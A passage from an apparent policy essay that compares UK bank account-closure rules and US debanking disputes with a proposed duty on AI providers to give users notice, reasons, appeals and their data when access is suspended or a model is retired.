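A small British firm now has more legal protection if its bank cuts it off than if its AI provider does. Since 28 April 2026, UK banks have usually had to give 90 days' notice before closing a newly opened account, explain the decision and say how to complain. A similar duty for AI models would require lawmakers to decide which providers it binds, which users it protects, what it requires and when providers are exempt. A modest duty with broad exceptions would probably fit best. Nearly every provider would have to give notice and reasons when nobody is in danger, and the largest would also have to decide appeals by a deadline. In an emergency, any provider could suspend a user first and justify the decision afterwards.

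### How British banks close accounts

In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account. *Account closure* (2025), a briefing by the law firm MFMac, traces the new rules to the dispute that followed. An independent report found that NatWest, which owns Coutts, had failed to communicate the decision properly.

Under the old rules, a bank could close an account on two months' notice without saying why. HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand why the account is closing. The bank must also mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an outside body that settles disputes with financial firms. The new rules apply only to open-ended contracts signed since they took effect.

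HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* (2023) describes what the government would count as an explanation for ending a customer's contract. A bank can't just tell customers that they broke its "Acceptable Use Policy". It has to identify which part they broke and why. If it is dropping a type of customer because of the cost or the risk to its reputation, it should say so. An AI provider's email that cited only a violation of its usage policy would not meet this standard.

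The bank owes neither notice nor an explanation in some cases, including when:

- it can't complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires
- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime
- a regulator or minister orders the closure

A customer who harasses staff or gave false information when opening the account loses the 90 days, but still gets a prompt explanation.

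The Treasury had planned to require banks to meet a higher standard, reasonable belief, before skipping the notice in cases of serious crime. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), it accepted the industry's argument that this standard would be too hard to meet. Under the final test, banks can act on suspicion, as Anthropic can, but their suspicion must be reasonable and concern a serious crime, whereas Anthropic can act on any suspected breach of its own rules.

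Another law can stop a bank from explaining why it closed an account. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, employees of banks and other regulated businesses can go to prison for up to two years for tipping off, which means revealing that someone has reported suspected money laundering when this is likely to prejudice an investigation. Employees who risk prison will probably say as little as possible, even when the customer is innocent and an explanation would be harmless. Because banks now have to explain most other closures, silence can also suggest to a guilty customer that someone has reported them. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *PAAF Newsletter June Edition* (2026), written by barristers, mentions a recent application for an injunction to stop a bank from closing accounts after such a report.

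The tipping-off offence would not normally apply to an AI provider. A legislature could therefore write a narrower rule for AI that lets the provider delay its explanation while the police need secrecy but requires it to explain afterwards.

The Treasury expects the new rules to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years, for learning the requirements and updating policies and systems. That figure excludes any losses from keeping unwanted customers for another month. Larger business customers can agree to waive the protections, but consumers, charities and the smallest businesses can't. It is too early to know whether banks now make fewer mistakes.

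### The American dispute over debanking

In the United States, the dispute is mostly about banks' reasons for "debanking" customers, which means refusing or dropping them, especially because of their politics or industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents from nine large banks. Its October 2026 report, described in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026), gives examples on both sides of politics. PNC refused a line of credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun-rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights.

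The OCC (2025) preliminarily found that banks restricted service to whole industries between 2020 and 2023, for instance by requiring extra approval before serving them. The banks often did this to protect their reputations rather than to avoid financial losses. The October report added that the banks "largely lacked clear and measurable standards" for judging reputational risks.

The report doesn't show how common debanking is, and the OCC accepted that politics had not clearly caused every refusal. Banks must also screen customers for financial crime. The OCC agreed that this can justify a refusal but warned that a bank could use it as a "pretext". The regulator's motives are in dispute too. President Trump ordered the investigation and is suing JPMorgan Chase for allegedly closing his accounts over politics, which the bank denies. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see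 Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and argued that reputational risk is real. Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* adds that the same regulators may later penalize banks for following today's requirements.

JPMorgan employees removed references to a conservative retailer's politics from internal records after the bank had repeatedly turned the retailer down, so a duty on AI providers to keep records would achieve little if the people who made a decision could edit them. Bank of America tried to win back a private-prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risks to the bank's reputation had barely changed. Reputation is therefore a poor ground for an emergency suspension. A provider could still end a contract over it, but only with full notice and an honest explanation.

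### Who would owe the duty, and to whom?

The widest option would cover every company that sells access to a model, as Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule would. A user who loses their only model is equally stuck whether the provider is large or small. Similarly, the Treasury refused to exempt small payment firms because customers would be confused about their rights.

A size threshold would spare start-ups the cost of an appeals department and still cover most users. Matt Huber and Holly Buck, whom Ramzanali and Rajan cite, suggested in 2025 that large AI systems could be regulated like utilities "at a certain scale". Officials could instead name the companies covered. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill on large technology platforms, would have given that job to two federal agencies. Officials can consider more than size, but in a market where the leader changes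 within months, customers might move to another company before officials finish studying the first.

Lawmakers could instead apply the duty only to providers that serve critical uses, much as financial regulators do with technology suppliers. This would include a small company that a size threshold would miss, such as one whose model sorts emergency calls. But a provider can't protect a use it doesn't know about, and a clinic's API requests may look like anyone else's. The clinic would have to register in advance, like the approved customers in *Deployment corrections*.

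These options can be combined. Every provider could be required to give notice, explain its reasons and return data, which would cost little. Only large providers would need to meet appeal deadlines. Any provider that accepted a registered critical user would have to offer temporary service while that user moved elsewhere.

Deciding which users the duty should protect is harder. If it covered every account, a reseller could demand notice for each of its 20,000 fake accounts. Limiting it to paying customers would leave out a distressed person who relies on a free chatbot. The provider could protect genuine users, paying or not, by checking identity when someone appeals. This would be less intrusive than collecting documents from everyone at sign-up, but it would still fail people who have no identity documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

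Some of the people affected by a cutoff are not the provider's customers. OpenAI closed its Assistants API in August 2026, and on the same day the automation company Zapier retired the features that relied on it. According to Kilo, which makes coding tools, small businesses that had never thought of themselves as OpenAI's customers lost their automations. OpenAI could hardly have notified them directly, so customers like Zapier would have to pass notices on.

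A provider can also target its customer's customer. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had curtailed xAI's use of Cursor, and call this an abuse of Anthropic's position. Musk's admission that xAI distilled OpenAI's models suggests that Anthropic may have had reason to be wary. But if a provider owes its duty only to direct customers, it would never have to explain such a restriction to a company in xAI's position.

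### What would providers have to do?

Users can avoid a ban more easily if they know what leads to one. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys how companies control models already in use, notes that Anthropic had not published its enforcement criteria in full. A provider could list the conduct it bans without revealing how many suspicious requests set off an alarm. Sitaraman also thinks it may matter who decides within a company, because a chief executive picking individual targets is very different from a department following published rules.

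The Treasury chose 90 days' notice for everyone, but customers need different amounts of time to switch. In the earlier formula, L was the daily loss, T the switching time and q the quality of the substitute. Each day of notice, up to T, lets the customer replace a day without service with a day on the substitute. If the provider gives N days, and N is no more than T, the customer saves

L × q × N

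With 20 days' notice, the unprepared support firm in the earlier example would save $320,000 ($20,000 × 80% × 20). Another 70 days' notice would save it nothing more. The firm that could switch in half a day would save only $9,500, however long the notice.

A provider can't observe T, and customers would exaggerate it. A law could use rough categories instead, such as 30 days for ordinary accounts, 90 for customers with fine-tuned models and six months for registered critical uses. Anthropic has already agreed to give US agencies six months if it leaves a country where they use Claude.

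Notice should also cover changes to a model that stays in service. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models how much they would invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the extra investment had shrunk by about a fifth. This matters to anyone relying on an older test. New York City, for instance, accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year.

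Facchini also found that providers gave less notice than they had promised in both cases that could be checked. The study recommends requiring providers to announce changes and to label each API response with the exact version that produced it. The label would cost almost nothing and would let customers know when to retest their products.

For the explanation, lawmakers could copy the statement of reasons in the EU's Digital Services Act, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes as the most developed record of its kind. The statement has to say how long a restriction will last, where relevant, which would help a suspended firm decide whether to wait or start switching to another provider.

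A person at the provider should decide each appeal by a deadline. Rory Van Loo, a law professor, proposed federal rules of procedure for online platforms in 2021, and AI providers could follow similar ones. An appeal can end in something between full access and a permanent ban. Sitaraman describes bans that expire after a set period, bans that end when the user completes training or otherwise shows they have changed, and readmission with closer monitoring. A security researcher whose work keeps setting off alarms might accept monitoring in return for a stable account.

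Users also need their data back in a usable form. Kilo reports that OpenAI provided no automatic way to move conversations out of the Assistants API, so developers had to export them by hand or lose them. The Data Act's 30-day period for retrieving data would be a reasonable minimum after any cut-off. The provider would not have to return abuse images or stolen files.

Help with moving to a replacement is harder to define. The #keep4o users whom Wu studied asked for compatibility support and adequate substitutes as well as time. Terms.Law's *AI vendor shutdown problem* advises companies to buy a function, such as summarising text, instead of a named model. If the original model became unavailable, the vendor would then owe them a comparable one that met a minimum standard. This would suit a firm that can test the summaries it receives, but nobody can write a minimum standard for a companion's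 personality.

Registered critical users would get a wind-down service while they moved elsewhere, similar to the transition that DORA requires for banks' critical functions. This service could be slower or more limited than normal. For example, a clinic might keep sorting messages on an older model, with a cap on requests and a person checking anything unusual.

### When would the duty give way?

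Users engaged in active, serious misuse should lose the right to notice. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse terrorists and criminal groups, or slow service to a known spammer. Unless the law defined serious misuse, a provider could apply the term to any breach. The definition could cover attacks on computer systems, fraud, weapons, child abuse and credible threats of violence. It would exclude sharing a password or writing an explicit novel, which the provider could still handle through the ordinary procedure.

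A dangerous flaw in the model can justify withdrawing it even if every customer has behaved well. The provider would have to show what the flaw allows people to do and why a filter or a limit on requests would not be enough. It would still owe refunds, an explanation, and help for users who rely on the model for critical services.

A legal order overrides the duty, but only as far as the two conflict. The British bank rules have a clause to this effect. If a government bars a provider from running a model for foreigners, the provider can still return their files and offer them another model. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* advises lawyers to reconsider the contract terms that cover such orders. Where the law allows, customers could ask for the text of the order to judge whether to challenge it.

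Non-payment needs no emergency power. A provider can send a reminder, give the customer a short time to pay and then stop the service.

Lack of capacity is the easiest excuse to abuse, because outsiders can't see how many chips are free. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for its best chips in order to serve an AI developer it had partnered with. A provider that is short of chips should reduce service by similar proportions for everyone except registered critical users, and keep figures that a reviewer can check.

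### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

A provider that sees an attack under way shouldn't have to hold a hearing before it stops the attack. It can compare the likely harm on each side. Suppose p is the chance that a flagged account is dangerous, H is the daily harm it would do to others and L is what an innocent user would lose each day. Suspension does less harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × L

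or, put another way, if p is greater than L ÷ (L + H). If H is $100,000 and the user is a freelancer who would lose $200 a day, a 0.2% chance of danger is enough. For a firm that would lose $20,000 a day, the chance has to be above about 17%.

So a fairly weak suspicion can justify a short suspension, but the more a customer depends on the service, the stronger the suspicion must be. A provider may suspend too readily because its contract usually makes the customer bear L, while an attack on someone else could badly damage the provider's reputation. Since p changes as soon as someone examines the evidence, a provider shouldn't rely on its first estimate for longer than an examination takes.

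One possible timetable would let the provider suspend access immediately but require it to tell the user within a day, unless secrecy is necessary. Once the user had appealed and proved their identity, a person would have to decide the appeal within three working days. The whole suspension could last no more than 14 days unless an outside reviewer extended it.

If the provider missed the deadline for deciding an appeal, the user's access would return automatically, which would give the provider a reason to hire enough reviewers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company's challenge to a shutdown order counts as refused if officials don't respond. Automatic return would apply only to users who had appealed, so thousands of abandoned fake accounts would stay closed.

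Several safeguards would make it harder for a provider to present a commercial decision as a safety measure. When it acted, the provider would have to make a timestamped record of its evidence and reasons, in a system that its sales and product staff could not edit. The JPMorgan case shows why those staff should not be able to change the record. An outside reviewer would then see the full file, including detection methods withheld from the user.

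The reviewer should also compare similar cases. If a provider suspended a rival's subsidiary over one leaked key but only warned other customers who leaked keys, it would have to explain the difference. A public register would help with this. European platforms already send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, but studies cited in *Record Sufficiency* found large differences in what the platforms submit, so an AI register would need stricter definitions.

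An ombudsman with a fixed term would be a better reviewer than a minister. The debanking dispute shows how easily an investigation of political discrimination can look political itself. In 2026, the US government was also buying from AI providers, regulating them and opposing Anthropic in court.

### Five cases

| Case | What the provider could do at once | What it would owe | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
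| Attacker in mid-operation | Suspend all linked accounts without warning | The rule broken, once secrecy is no longer needed; an appeal after an identity check | A person confirms the evidence |
| Clinic wrongly flagged | Block the suspicious requests or one employee's login | Same-day contact, reasons and at least a limited service | Full access returns if the provider misses its deadline |
| Customer bought by a rival | Restrict access only if it has evidence of misuse | Full notice and the real reason | Reviewer compares similar customers |
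| Users attached to a retiring model | Add safeguards, or close the model to new users | Notice, exported chats and time to try a substitute | Reviewer checks any claim that safety required shorter notice |
| Model with a newly found dangerous flaw | Withdraw it for everyone | Explanation, refunds and fallbacks for critical users | Outside experts examine the evidence |

An attacker may be using a key stolen from an honest company. The provider should shut off that key at once and give the company a new one as soon as it has secured its systems. Cutting off the whole company as if it were the attacker would add to the harm the theft had already done.

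In the clinic's case, a nurse may have asked about lethal doses because a patient had taken one. The provider can't know this from the first alert, but it can call the clinic. In the meantime, it can block only the login that triggered the alert, so that appointments and routine messages keep running. If the evidence suggested that criminals controlled the entire account, the provider would have to suspend it and move the clinic to a separate, restricted service.

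When a provider's rival buys one of its customers, a notice rule would be of limited help. Cursor got 75 days' notice, 15 fewer than a 90-day rule would require, while Windsurf got less than five. Ramzanali and Wheeler would also forbid providers from cutting off customers for competing with them. A notice rule is simpler to enforce because nobody has to prove a motive, and it is probably enough when the customer can buy a comparable model elsewhere. When the customer can't, 90 days' notice only delays the damage, and the case for forbidding such cutoffs becomes much stronger.

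If OpenAI had given 90 days' notice in January 2026, access to GPT-4o would have ended on 29 April instead of 13 February. Some users with an unhealthy attachment to the model would have had another 75 days with it. OpenAI could have reduced the risk of harm by keeping out new users and continuing to send distressed people to a different model. If a fault in the model was encouraging suicides and no safeguard was effective, ending access much sooner would be justified.

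When a new flaw is found in a model, the hardest decision is whether to keep the model running for a few critical users. As in the rabies scenario, that is safe only if the provider can keep attackers out of those users' accounts.

### Objections

The exception for serious misuse mostly answers the objection that notice would help attackers copy files or finish a theft, because a suspected attacker would get no notice. An attacker whom the provider doesn't suspect already has access and loses nothing by being told later. Giving reasons is riskier, because even if the provider names only the rule, someone who loses accounts in different ways can learn which behaviour the provider detects. Letting providers withhold reasons in cases of organised misuse would reduce this problem but not remove it.

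Having people review appeals would cost a significant amount at the scale of Anthropic's bans. At 15 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals from the first half of 2026 would take 99,500 hours to review, or about 100 people working for six months. If users trusted the process more and appealed three times as often, it would take about 300 people. A company of Anthropic's size can probably afford that. Banned users could also submit millions of AI-written appeals, which is another reason to check identity before a person reads the case.

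A duty to serve might also slow an emergency withdrawal, even one the law plainly allowed, because lawyers may tell executives to wait for better evidence in case a reviewer later disagrees. The law can reduce this fear by requiring reviewers to judge the decision on what the provider knew at the time, and by protecting the provider from damages if it acted honestly and kept proper records. Some fear would remain, because banks' experience suggests that regulators sometimes change their minds about what they wanted, and a provider that has just withdrawn its most profitable model will have many angry customers.

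A harder objection to answer is that providers may accept fewer customers if they find it difficult to drop them. They would probably start by refusing newcomers, people in poor countries and anyone whose work looks risky. A probation period would help, with full protection starting after, say, three months of normal use. British law goes further in banking by requiring designated banks to offer eligible consumers a basic account. A legislature could similarly require the largest AI providers to offer a basic model, but several companies already give away access to capable models, so there isn't much need for such a rule yet.

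Fixed duties also favour large firms, because a company with 50 employees can't spread the cost of an appeals team over millions of users. Applying the strictest deadlines only to large providers removes much of this advantage, but it gives a start-up's customers weaker rights, which the Treasury wanted to avoid in banking. Small providers could share an ombudsman, or voluntarily promise the stronger protections to attract cautious customers.

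Finally, competition and open-weight models may make the whole duty unnecessary. A firm with a tested model on its own machines needs little protection, and a provider known for sudden bans may lose business to its rivals. Ramzanali and Wheeler cite internet companies that blocked their rivals, which is a reason to doubt this. However, the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

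Competition among providers is a good argument against making any of them serve a customer forever, but a much weaker one against requiring them to give notice and reasons when they end service, because even a customer with ten possible suppliers needs time to switch.
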